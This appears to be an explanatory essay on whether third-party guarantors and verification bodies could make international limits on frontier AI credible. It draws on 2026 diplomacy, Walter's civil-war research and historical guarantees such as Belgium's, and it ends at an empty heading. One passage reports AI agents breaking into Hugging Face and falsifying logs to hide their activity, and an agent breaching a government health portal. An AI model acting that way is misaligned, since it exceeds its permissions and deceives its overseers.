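# Credibility of third-party guarantees and verification bodies in international AI agreements

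## The commitment problem and the AI agreements now under discussion

In a third-party guarantee, an outside state, coalition or organisation (the guarantor) promises to enforce an agreement between others, or to protect a party that a breach harms. A verification body only gathers evidence on whether the parties comply and reports what it finds. Diplomats have long used guarantees and verification bodies in peace settlements and arms control. In September 2026 the leaders of about twenty countries asked members of the United Nations to consider an institution that could help verify compliance with rules on frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable models at any given time. The United States and China, the two leading developers of such models, did not join them, but that same week they agreed with each other on a way to report AI accidents and on further talks.

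### Why two states that want a limit may still race

Suppose two rival states, A and B, both have companies that train frontier models. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and at the frontier it takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Both governments would rather cap training than race, because they expect a race to be expensive and dangerous and to leave neither much better off. They may still fail to agree, because each knows the other could defect in either of two ways. B, for example, could sign and go on training in secret. Or it could respect the cap for three years while building power stations and chip factories, then leave openly once it expects to win the race.

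This is a commitment problem. The parties prefer a deal to no deal, but at least one of them cannot convince the other that it will keep the deal later. They lack a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because the promiser either cannot break it or would be worse off if it did. Even if B's government is sincere when it signs, A still has to consider what B will want three years later.

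Some invented numbers show what would have to change. Give each state 3 points if both keep the cap and 1 point if both race. A state that cheats successfully gets 5, and the state it leaves behind gets −10. Let *p* be the chance that somebody exposes the cheating within the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs, from the start of cheating, to gain an advantage others can no longer reverse. After exposure the race resumes, so the cheater gets 1 point, minus any penalty *F* that an outsider imposes. On average, then, cheating is worth

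5(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *F*) = 5 − *p*(4 + *F*).

Keeping the cap is worth 3. Cheating therefore does not pay as long as

*p* ≥ 2 / (4 + *F*).

With no penalty, the loss of the deal is the only deterrent, and the chance of timely exposure has to be at least 50%. A penalty of 4 points lowers the requirement to 25%. If B thinks the guarantor would impose that penalty only half the time, the expected penalty is 2 points and the requirement rises to about 33%. If *p* is zero, no penalty of any size helps, because it would never be imposed.

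A also has to decide whether to sign. If it puts the chance of successful cheating by B at *q*, signing is worth 3(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 3 − 13*q*, compared with 1 point for racing. A therefore signs only if *q* is below about 15%. An outsider could promise to shield A from the worst of the damage, so that A loses 2 points instead of 10 if it falls behind. A would then sign if *q* were below 40%, even though the promise does not make B any more honest.

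If B instead leaves openly, and perhaps lawfully, there is nothing to expose, so a high *p* does not help. In many other agreements, the threat of retaliation keeps the parties compliant. A state that raises tariffs this year, for example, can expect tariffs in return next year. But this threat works only if the victim can still hurt the state that left. Whether a lead in AI would last long enough to remove that ability is an open question, and much of the difficulty of an AI agreement depends on the answer. If followers can always catch up within a year or two, the problem resembles a trade dispute, but if they cannot, a single well-timed exit could give the departing state a permanent advantage.

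All of this assumes that both states want the cap, which is far from clear for the United States and China. An opinion article in The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, explains why each might refuse. A slowdown confined to American companies would handicap only them, while one that also bound China would freeze the race with the United States ahead. China is also adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so a cap agreed now would hold it back just as that advantage began to matter. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that US President Donald Trump told reporters in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year.

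A guarantor can reduce distrust between governments that want a deal, but it cannot make them want one. If Trump's words describe what Washington wants, the obstacle at present is lack of interest, and a guarantee would not help. Outsiders will find it hard to tell lack of interest from distrust, though. A government that expects its rival to cheat will also say that it has no interest in slowing down, and it might say something else if it believed that the rival could be held to its word. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, observed that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, which is consistent with both explanations. VOA, the US international broadcaster, reported his view that this competition complicates any talks on cooperation.

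### Four jobs for an outsider

People who call for "international oversight" of AI may want an outsider to do any of four jobs. The outsider can detect a breach by collecting evidence of what a party has done. It can judge whether that evidence amounts to a violation of what the party promised. It can punish the violator. Or it can protect the victim, for instance by defending it or compensating it for its losses.

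A verification body usually detects violations and sometimes judges them, while a guarantor promises to punish violations or protect against them. Enforcement here means penalizing a violator or physically stopping the violation, so it is the guarantor's role, and a body that can only report violations does not enforce the agreement.

The nuclear field shows how states can assign verification and enforcement to different bodies. Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gather the evidence, and the agency's Board of Governors decides whether a state has failed to comply with its safeguards obligations. The Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. A state may therefore trust the inspectors and still doubt that the Council will act.

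These jobs address different risks. Detection comes first in dealing with secret cheating, because no one can penalize a violation without detecting it. Detection and judgment are nearly useless when a party leaves openly. The remaining party then needs either a penalty that still hurts the departing party after it leaves or protection from the effects of its exit. A promise to provide either one is credible only if the guarantor has a stake in the agreement, is willing to use force if necessary, and can show that willingness beforehand.

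To prove that it is not training a forbidden model, a state also has to let someone inspect data centres and methods it would prefer to hide, and the state in the lead may be the most reluctant to do so. Trump gave a similar reason for keeping cooperation with China narrow. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was speaking about integration with China in general, but the same reluctance would apply to foreign inspections.

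### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Measured against the four jobs, the arrangements that governments reached or proposed between September and November 2026 leave most of the columns empty.

| Arrangement | Detect | Judge | Punish | Protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Only what each government chooses to report | No | No | No |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | No | No | No | No |
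| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Proposed: a body able to "enable verification" | Left open | No | No |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security | Some independent testing of companies' models | No | No | No |
| UN scientific panel | No; it assesses the technology | No | No | No |

The incident channel came out of Chinese President Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in late September. The two governments announced they would set up a line of communication for AI-related incidents and scheduled a separate AI dialogue for November. The US calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology.

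Much of the channel's design was still undecided. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger for using it would be an autonomous AI agent (a program that pursues a task over many steps on its own) breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. In July, for example, nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

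Triolo said that before either government could report such a case, it would need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to tell it about serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on a threshold for notification and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a threshold tied to serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both leaders should hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems.

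A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misreading. If an American agent escapes a test and disables a Chinese hospital, an early call from Washington may persuade Beijing that it was an accident. Neither side has to trust the other much for this to work, because the government that makes the call usually wants its rival to believe it. But a government that cheated with a secret training run would have every reason to stay silent, and the other side could not use the channel to check. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the current relationship can bear, though he also saw value in dialogue as a way to build confidence. Triolo expected the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

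Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. China said in its official account that the two sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI and drug controls and would draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. The White House had not yet published its own account when the first reports appeared.

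US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account of the meeting, telling the television channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents his account alongside that of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported that Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent described a bilateral understanding about military use, whereas Xinhua described Xi urging cooperation in broader terms, without the military detail.

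Even as Bessent describes it, this is at most a security assurance, a political statement of intended support or restraint that is weaker than a binding duty to act. It does not cover the training of frontier models. An outsider could not judge whether either government had breached it, because the two have not published a common text that defines a major military action or says how much human involvement would be enough. Trump added a personal condition when he told Xi that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge.

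The Chinese readout did not mention chips, although they were the most concrete AI dispute of that week. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from reaching advanced American AI chips through data centres outside China. These controls harm China, but they fit the punishing job in the table above poorly. A penalty supports an agreement when it falls on a party that breaks its word and spares a party that keeps it, and these controls are not tied to any Chinese promise about AI training. Trump suggested to Fox News that sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China might become possible in two or three years, once the chips are no longer the most advanced. That concession would depend on the passage of time, so Beijing could not earn it by restraint.

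### What other governments have proposed

The most ambitious proposal came from two smaller states, Finland and Norway. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched it as a joint statement on 21 September, during the UN's annual gathering of leaders in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya and Singapore.

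They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and evaluations by independent experts who have enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider founding an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states once a model passes certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

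The comparison makes the statement seem somewhat stronger than it is. To "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors or only publishing methods for national authorities to use. Convening states once a model crosses a threshold would bring them together, but the signatories did not say who would then decide whether anyone had broken a rule. They mentioned no penalties and no protection for a state that kept to the rules while another did not. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement binds nobody, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Nor does it ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Even if governments adopted the idea in full, they would have a verification body but still need a guarantor.

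The missing signatories matter more than the statement's wording. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at the launch, though the statement remained open to them. Without the United States and China, the signatories cannot subject the most important companies to inspection.

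Washington and Beijing both stayed away, but their positions differed. Trump told the UN that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting dialogue drift toward global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same Council meeting that the UN had an important role and that states should form a "consensus-based" global framework soon. The Irish Times noted that Beijing does not object to international oversight within the UN. However, if "consensus-based" meant that a UN body could reach findings only when all its members agreed, any member could block a finding against itself, and the body could detect breaches but not judge them.

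On 9 November France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands joined in a French initiative, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. The companies committed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The initiative thus obtained promises from the developers themselves, which the September signatories did not. But Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Bessent and the prime ministers of Britain and Japan did join French President Emmanuel Macron's video meeting on the initiative, according to the French presidency's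 list in cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, which shows some willingness to talk but does not commit their governments to anything.

The UN already has one standing body in this field, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to draw together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and to publish a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a United Nations timeline. Its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, came out on the day of the Finnish-Norwegian launch. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both the brief and the launch, and WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026)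 reported that he encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel.

That encouragement reflects the panel's reliance on published research and on what outside experts are willing to contribute. The panel studies what the technology can do and how it might fail, and it has no mandate to examine whether a government has kept a promise. Its assessments could help states decide where to set a capability threshold, but it could not establish whether a country had crossed that threshold because it has no access to the country's models and data centres.

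## When a third-party guarantee is believable

No AI agreement has a guarantor yet, so evidence on when to believe a guarantor's promise has to come from other fields. Much of it comes from civil wars, where outsiders have often promised to protect enemies who lay down their arms. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, the political scientist Barbara Walter (1997) notes that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, but only 20% of civil wars did. Many of the enemies in these civil wars had agreed on terms, and Walter argued that they went back to war because neither side could believe the other would keep them. Other scholars blamed ethnic hatred or stakes that nobody could divide.

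### Why enemies in a civil war cannot trust a settlement

When two states make peace, each keeps its army and withdraws behind its own border. If one attacks again, the other is in roughly the same position as before the settlement, and may have used the pause to resupply. States often accept that much risk.

A government and its rebels do not have this option. To reunite the country, they have to merge or disband their separate armies and hand over their territory. After that, neither side can punish the other for breaking the terms or survive an attack. In *Designing Transitions from Civil War* (1999), Walter described how one side could exploit this weakness by launching a surprise attack, or by taking over the new state and permanently shutting its former enemy out of government. Both sides can see these temptations before they sign, so they have little reason to believe each other's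 promises to resist them, even if the promises are sincere. They may therefore keep fighting even after they have agreed on how to settle their dispute.

The two sides could try to disarm in small, matched steps, but Walter thought this would only postpone the problem. Even on a gradual schedule, one side eventually becomes too weak to defend itself, and an opponent who means to attack can wait until then. A side that foresees this has reason to stop complying earlier. Walter added that people who would face annihilation if a plan failed may find it unacceptable even if it has a 95% chance of being safe. New institutions offer little reassurance because former fighters from both sides staff them. Robert Mugabe, who led rebels against the white government of Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), said in 1977 that he would rather give Prime Minister Ian Smith every seat in parliament and control the army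 himself than win a majority and leave Smith the army.

The remaining option is an outside guarantor that protects both sides until a new government and a new national army exist. An attack during the transition would then hurt the attacker more than it helped, so each side's promise becomes credible, provided that both sides believe the guarantor.

### What makes the guarantor itself believable

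Walter gave three conditions for a believable guarantee. The guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the promise, such as investments, strategic concerns, old colonial ties or loyalty to an ally. It must be willing to use force and have enough to punish whichever side breaks the treaty. It should also be able to show its resolve through actions that require some sacrifice, such as stationing troops on borders or near the places where fighters assemble, or getting its own government's approval in advance.

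A guarantor does not need to station all of that force in the country. Britain secured the Zimbabwean settlement of 1979 with 1,200 Commonwealth troops. Walter described them as a tripwire because an attack on them would have drawn in a much stronger state. In 1972, Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia, whose country was far stronger than either Sudanese side, gave Sudan's southern rebels little more than a personal promise of safety.

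A guarantor can be believable without being neutral. Britain favoured the white Rhodesians, and Walter thought this bias made that vulnerable minority feel safer. She was more doubtful about guarantees that several states share through an international organisation, because if any member hesitates, the anxious parties take it as a sign that nobody will act.

### The record in 41 civil wars

To test the argument, Walter examined all 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Each had caused at least 1,000 battle deaths a year within a recognised state, with the government as a main combatant and effective resistance from both sides. In 17 of them, the enemies negotiated face to face about the substance of the war. She counted a settlement as successful if all the combatants had drafted it, it left the opposition intact and it ended the war for at least five years. A guarantee could be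 weak (a public promise by the guarantor's leader or envoy), moderate (at least 500 soldiers in place before the parties began to carry out the treaty) or strong (at least 10,000).

| | Wars with negotiations | Reached a settlement | Settlement succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a guarantee | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Without a guarantee | 11 | 7 | 2 |

The six guaranteed settlements were those in Lebanon (1958 and 1976), the Dominican Republic (1965), Sudan (1972), Zimbabwe (1979) and Nicaragua (1989). The failures are better evidence of the cause, because in China, Greece, Laos, Chad and Uganda the enemies agreed on terms without a guarantor and then returned to war. If hatred or an indivisible prize had been the only obstacle, they should not have been able to agree. Some may have signed only to gain time, although Walter tried to exclude talks held in bad faith.

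Colombia (1958) and Yemen (1970) reached lasting settlements on their own. Walter noted that the rival parties in these two countries did not command organised armies. Yemen's royalists, for instance, had to bargain with tribal sheikhs for fighters before every sizeable operation. Neither side therefore had to go through a defenceless period in which it needed protection. This explanation fits the theory well, but it was made after the fact to account for two exceptions.

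A guarantee predicted success better than any of the rival explanations. Long wars and wars with many deaths relative to population were more likely to end in a settlement, but among the 17 wars with negotiations, neither length nor death rate made a difference. Mediation, ethnic division and the ease of dividing the territory had no clear effect either. Of the rival explanations, only a military stalemate helped, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.78 for a guarantee, where 1 is a perfect match.

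Walter also found that settlements with weak guarantees tended to be detailed. In Sudan, the south got a regional government, its own tax revenue and half the positions in the army's southern command. In Lebanon in 1958, by contrast, about 14,000 American troops backed an agreement that only set up a four-member cabinet. Terms that leave each side some power of its own seem to reduce what the guarantor has to supply, though six cases are only weak evidence for this.

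### How much weight six cases can bear

The record of six successes in six cases depends on some debatable classifications. Walter noted that massive foreign forces blur the line between a settlement the parties chose and one an outsider imposed. She counted such forces as a guarantee "if they brought peace", which builds success into the definition. Both Lebanese cases fall under this rule. The 1976 settlement is also doubtful because historians usually date Lebanon's civil war from 1975 to 1990.

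Chad raises the opposite problem. In 1979 its factions signed an accord under which Guinea, Benin and Congo were to send a neutral force. The force did not arrive on schedule, and the new unity government broke down by the following March. Walter classified this as a war without a guarantee. But enemies deciding whether to disarm have reason to fear that a promised force will not arrive, so excluding Chad from the guaranteed cases makes guarantees look more reliable than they were. In Sudan, the peace lasted eleven years and collapsed in 1983. Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), cited it as an example of what a five-year cut-off can miss.

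The next table changes these classifications one at a time, and each change carries over to the rows below. The last column shows how often guarantees would appear to do at least this well if they made no difference and the successes fell at random among the 17 wars.

| Classification | Held with a guarantee | Held without one | Chance of this by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's own | 6 of 6 | 2 of 11 | 1 in 440 |
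| Chad had a guarantee | 6 of 7 | 2 of 10 | 1 in 75 |
| Lebanon's 1976 settlement failed | 5 of 7 | 2 of 10 | 1 in 19 |
| Sudan's settlement failed | 4 of 7 | 2 of 10 | 1 in 7 |

The last row is harsh on Haile Selassie, who had promised safety only during a transition. Still, just three changes weaken the result from striking to suggestive.

Guarantors may also choose easy cases. If states offer guarantees only where peace would have held anyway, guarantees will accompany lasting peace without causing it. Walter's main reply was to look at what the parties did once they had resolved everything else. In Uganda in December 1985, the government and the rebels had already agreed on a joint army and a shared military council. Their accord relied on a peacekeeping force from Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada. Britain and Canada declined to take part, and the two sides never carried out the terms.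 This is good evidence that the parties wanted a guarantee, but Britain and Canada may have stayed away because they expected the peace to fail. Dwyer wrote in *Window for Peace* in 2017 that nobody had yet systematically studied the process behind such guarantees.

Later research on peacekeeping addresses this worry with more cases. Fortna examined 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars and found that peacekeepers reduced the risk of renewed war after 1989 by almost 70%, once she controlled for differences in how fragile the peace was likely to be. For the whole period from 1947 to 1999, the reduction was about 30% and could have been due to chance. Without these controls, the difference was small, with war resuming in 42% of the cases without peacekeepers and 39% of those with them. The controls matter because peacekeepers who came with the parties' consent tended to go where neither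 side had won, and peace is more fragile there. Toft, in *Ending Civil Wars*, likewise found that wars are more likely to recur after a negotiated settlement than after a victory.

Fortna's results are stronger evidence for the value of outside missions in general than for the value of force. Walter had concluded that observers without military backup would do little to help negotiations or uphold the resulting treaty. In Fortna's data for the years after 1989, observer missions reduced the risk of another war by about 81% and lightly armed traditional missions by 86%, while missions with a mandate to impose peace reduced it by only 43%. Each category contains no more than a dozen cases, so the ranking is uncertain. Both scholars could also be right about different stages. Fortna studied whether peace lasts after fighting stops, and a promise of force may still matter earlier, when enemies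 are deciding whether to sign.

Three settlements in Central America count against the claim that enemies always need an outsider with soldiers. In *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, Peceny and Stanley (2001) found that Nicaragua had the strongest security guarantees but became the least stable of the three countries, while El Salvador and Guatemala did better without any forceful guarantee. They attributed the better results to local leaders' acceptance of democratic rules, under international pressure. The cases do not show that enemies can manage alone, because the United Nations (UN) sent peacekeepers to both El Salvador and Guatemala.

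Walter, Fortna and Lise Howard later reviewed the whole field in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020). They judged the link between peacekeepers and peace to be remarkably strong despite well-known problems in the research, and said that scholars should now study how, when and why peacekeeping works. But peacekeepers rarely go to countries with large armies. Fortna noted that India, Nigeria, Mexico and the Philippines all resisted peacekeeping in their own civil wars, and that nobody had sent peacekeepers to civil wars inside Russia or China. The record therefore provides little evidence about whether outsiders can restrain a powerful state, a gap that matters a great deal for AI agreements.

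### How likely the guarantor has to be to act

A guarantor does not have to be certain to act. Let *g* be what a party gains by cheating, *p* again the chance of timely exposure, *q* the chance that the guarantor then acts, and *L* the loss it imposes. (In the earlier example of states A and B, *q* meant something else, the chance of successful cheating.) A cheater pays *L* only if both things happen, so on average it expects to lose *p* × *q* × *L*. It complies if

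*g* ≤ *p* × *q* × *L*.

With invented values of *g* = 10, *p* = 0.8 and *L* = 40, the condition becomes 10 ≤ 32*q*, so *q* must be at least 0.3125. A guarantor that would act about one time in three is enough. If detection becomes harder and *p* drops to 0.4, *q* must be at least 0.625. Below *p* = 0.25, even a guarantor that always acts cannot deter cheating. This version leaves out what a cheater loses when the deal collapses, to keep the guarantor's part separate. Counting that loss would lower the required *q*. It may also help explain why unarmed observers can do some good, because they raise *p* and the other side penalizes cheating by ending its cooperation.

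If the parties doubt that a guarantor will act, a harsher threat can make cheating more likely. Imposing a harsher penalty usually does more harm to the guarantor, so the parties may be less likely to believe the threat. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance (*q* = 0.4) that the guarantor would impose a loss of 40. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.4 × 40 = 12.8, which is enough to deter cheating. If the guarantor doubles the threatened loss to 80 and *q* falls to 15%, the expected penalty drops to 0.8 × 0.15 × 80 = 9.6, which is not enough.

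The *q* in this inequality is the potential cheater's own estimate, so a guarantor that intends to act may still fail to deter a government that thinks the guarantor is bluffing. The two sides' estimates can also differ. Britain's bias may have reassured the white Rhodesians, but the rebels had to believe that Britain would act against white forces too. The potential victim also has to be willing to sign, and it may want far better odds than one in three.

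### Who makes the guarantor keep its word

After a violation, the guarantor will act if its stake in the agreement, plus the damage to its reputation from doing nothing, is worth at least as much as the losses it would take by acting. If its stake is worth 6 and the damage to its reputation 3, the total is 9, so it will not act when the losses would be 12. It will act if it has already stationed troops in the country and the further losses would be only 8. The parties' estimate of *q* is their guess about how this comparison will come out when a violation occurs.

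Each of Walter's conditions changes at least one of these quantities. Self-interest raises the stake, and military strength lowers the cost of acting and makes a large *L* possible. Troops on the ground lower the cost further and make inaction more embarrassing. A bluffing government would be reluctant to pay for such a deployment, so the deployment gives the parties some evidence that the guarantor is not bluffing.

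A third-party guarantee is itself a promise, so it has its own commitment problem. A second guarantor could promise to punish the first for inaction, but someone would then have to enforce the second promise. To be believable, the chain has to end with a state that would act for its own reasons or has made backing out worse for itself than acting.

A third-party guarantee is weakest when it ultimately rests on the guarantor's reputation, because a government can care about its reputation and still decide that protecting it isn't worth the sacrifice. US President Bill Clinton warned in 1993 that leaving Somalia early would harm American "credibility with friends and allies", but nearly all American troops had left by the end of March 1994.

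Adding guarantors may help little if their decisions are linked. If two states each have an independent 20% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 36%, which is above the 31.25% threshold in the example. But each may hold back in the hope that the other will act, and the same crisis or trade interest may deter both. The combined chance could then be little better than that of one state alone.

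A strong stake is also a danger to the parties, because a guarantor that cares enough to intervene may have aims other than upholding the agreement. Syria satisfied Walter's test of strength because it could occupy Lebanon, and its troops stayed there until 2005. Parties need some confidence that a guarantor will act when it should and leave when its task ends.

### From a transition to an open-ended limit

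In Walter's cases, the guarantor had to keep former enemies safe only until a new government and army took over. Where outside forces left before that, as in Laos and Vietnam after the 1973 ceasefires, war resumed. Walter observed that the outsiders' presence did nothing to help negotiations succeed because they had no intention of staying past a certain date, which they had often announced.

A limit on AI training may have no comparable end. The reason for the limit and the temptation to break it both remain unless someone finds a way to make the most capable models safe. Suppose the parties are certain at first that the guarantor would act, but each year it has a 5% chance of permanently losing the will to do so, perhaps after a change of government. After three years *q* is still about 0.86, but after 23 years it is below the 0.3125 required in the example. If better technology doubles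 the gain from cheating in the meantime, the requirement rises to 0.625, and *q* falls below that after ten years.

The parties to any AI agreement would also differ from the civil war parties in Walter's theory. The United States and China would keep their armies and nuclear weapons, so they would resemble the states in her theory that can take a risk on peace because a breach leaves them no worse off than before. This makes a guarantor less necessary but also harder to find, since her second condition requires the guarantor to have enough force to punish either side. In this respect, guarantees between states are a closer precedent than guarantees in civil wars.

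But an AI pause could still create the kind of weakness that disarmament creates in a civil war, if the state that kept its word could not catch up after the other broke it. Suppose frontier models improve by one step a year and B trains in secret while A pauses. A needs six months to find out and another six to restart its own programme, which puts B one step ahead. If A can then copy some of B's methods and advance by 1.5 steps a year, it draws level after two years. But if B's new models speed up its research to two steps a year, the gap grows by half a step every year, and A cannot catch up while these rates last.

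How quickly A can restart depends partly on the terms of the pause. A state that keeps its chips, data centres and research teams could resume within months, while one that has dismantled them might need years. Walter found that former enemies feared attack more when they faced demands to disarm, and felt safer when each could keep weapons the other could see. By the same logic, governments might sign a pause more readily if it left their capacity idle and visible. But idle capacity also shortens the breakout time, because a cheater could restart just as quickly.

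The state that is behind when the pause begins has more to fear from cheating. If the American lead is about a year, the minimum that Trump claimed, and both states advance at the same speed, a year of secret Chinese training would only bring China level, while a year of secret American training would leave China two years behind. China would therefore need protection more, and the state it needed protection from would be the one an outsider would find hardest to punish.

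A lead that cannot be reversed would weaken the guarantor as well. A state with such a lead may be able to withstand sanctions that would have hurt it a year earlier. If *L* falls from 40 to 10 in the example, *q* would have to be 1.25 to deter cheating. Since no probability can exceed 1, even a fully reliable guarantor would not deter a cheater that expects to hold out until that point.

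## How guarantees between states have held up

Powerful states have often guaranteed a weaker state's borders, neutrality or even constitution, and some of these guarantees were later tested. Those that failed did so in three ways: the guarantor had never taken on a binding duty, it had a duty but did not act, or it acted for its own ends. Even a guarantor that keeps its word may not prevent an attack. Britain's guarantee of Belgium did not stop Germany from invading in 1914, though Britain then went to war as it had promised.

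### Guarantees, alliances and assurances

In international law, a guarantee is a state's promise to uphold an obligation or status that concerns others, such as a border or a country's neutrality. The guarantor is obliged to help if anyone violates it. Before the First World War, the major powers had guaranteed the neutrality of Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg. In earlier centuries, the word also covered oaths and hostages. A ruler who held his rival's son hostage could punish a breach at once, whereas a state that relies on a guarantor has to wait for the guarantor to decide whether to act.

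Members of an alliance usually promise to defend each other against outsiders. NATO members, for example, agree in Article 5 of their treaty to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. A guaranteed state may have no duty to defend its guarantors in return. Belgium only had to stay neutral, and its guarantee applied to every attacker, including the guarantors themselves.

A security assurance creates no duty to defend anyone. Nuclear-armed states have given two kinds of assurance to states without nuclear weapons. A negative assurance is a promise not to use nuclear weapons against them, and a positive assurance is a promise to help them if someone else uses nuclear weapons against them.

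### Whether each guarantor must act alone

If several states guarantee the same thing, they have to settle who must act when some hold back. Under a joint and several guarantee, each guarantor owes help even if it has to act alone. The term comes from the law of debt, where a creditor can demand the whole sum from any one borrower. Under a collective guarantee, a guarantor has to act only if the others act with it.

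In 1839 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. Their guarantee is usually read as joint and several, meaning that each power's duty did not depend on the others. In 1867 France and Prussia nearly went to war over Luxembourg, and a conference in London settled the crisis by making the duchy neutral under the powers' "collective guarantee". The British Foreign Secretary, Lord Stanley, soon told Parliament that no power would have to act on its own under it.

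Under Stanley's interpretation, the guarantee was worth little because the most likely invaders of Luxembourg were guarantors. If the duty arises only when all the guarantors act together, an attack by one of them cancels it. Even if the attacker's participation is not required, the odds of joint action are poor. Luxembourg had seven guarantors. If the other six each had an even chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would act is about 98%, but the chance that all six would is under 2%. An AI agreement with a collective guarantee would have the same flaw if the United States and China were among the guarantors.

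Germany tested both guarantees in August 1914. Britain did not go to war when Germany occupied Luxembourg on 2 August, but it declared war on 4 August, the day Germany invaded Belgium. Britain's interest in Belgium probably explains this difference better than the joint and several form of the Belgian guarantee. Belgium, unlike Luxembourg, has a coast facing England, and the British cabinet had concluded on 29 July that a violation of Belgium would raise a question of policy more than of legal obligation.

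### Belgium, where Britain kept its word

The guarantors had their own interests in Belgium from the start. Fuehr (1915), in *The Neutrality of Belgium*, traces the guarantee to a conference of the five powers that opened in London in 1830, after the Belgians had rebelled against Dutch rule. Britain's Lord Palmerston wanted to keep France out of Belgium. The French envoy, Talleyrand, accepted neutrality and then almost immediately proposed dividing the country between France, the Netherlands and Prussia. The powers also promised not to seek territory or exclusive influence there. When the Dutch king invaded in 1831, France sent an army at once and stopped him, although the final treaty was still eight years away.

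The wording of the guarantee changed during the negotiations. In the first draft, of January 1831, the five powers explicitly guaranteed Belgium's "perpetual neutrality" and the "integrity and inviolability of its territory". Article 7 of the final treaty, as *Primary Documents* reproduces it, only requires Belgium to be "an Independent and perpetually Neutral State" and to observe that neutrality towards others. A separate clause guaranteed all the articles. Fuehr, who argued Germany's side during the war, called the neutrality clause "considerably modified", but he also recorded that the powers had promised to guarantee that the whole settlement would be carried out, so the change gave Germany little excuse.

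Germany had inherited Prussia's duty to guarantee Belgian neutrality, but it invaded Belgium in August 1914 because that was the fastest route to Paris. The German government asked Britain to disregard the treaty, which it called a "scrap of paper". Britain refused and entered the war, but Germany still occupied most of Belgium for four years.

One explanation is that Germany doubted Britain would fight. British ministers had disagreed until the last days, and their ultimatum reached Berlin only after German troops had crossed the border. Another explanation is that Germany would have invaded even if it had been certain of British intervention, because it expected to defeat France before Britain's small army could make much difference. Suppose a quick victory was worth 40 points to Germany and it expected British intervention to take away 25. An open invasion was certain to be detected, so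 even with a fully reliable guarantor the expected penalty would have been 25 points, too low to deter Germany.

Britain gave a clearer warning in 1870, during the Franco-Prussian War, than it did in 1914. It signed a treaty with each side, promising to help defend Belgium against whichever violated Belgian neutrality, and neither army marched through the country. This suggests an early warning helps. However, neither army needed the Belgian route as much as Germany did in 1914, so the same warning might have failed then.

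### Guarantors that never took on the duty

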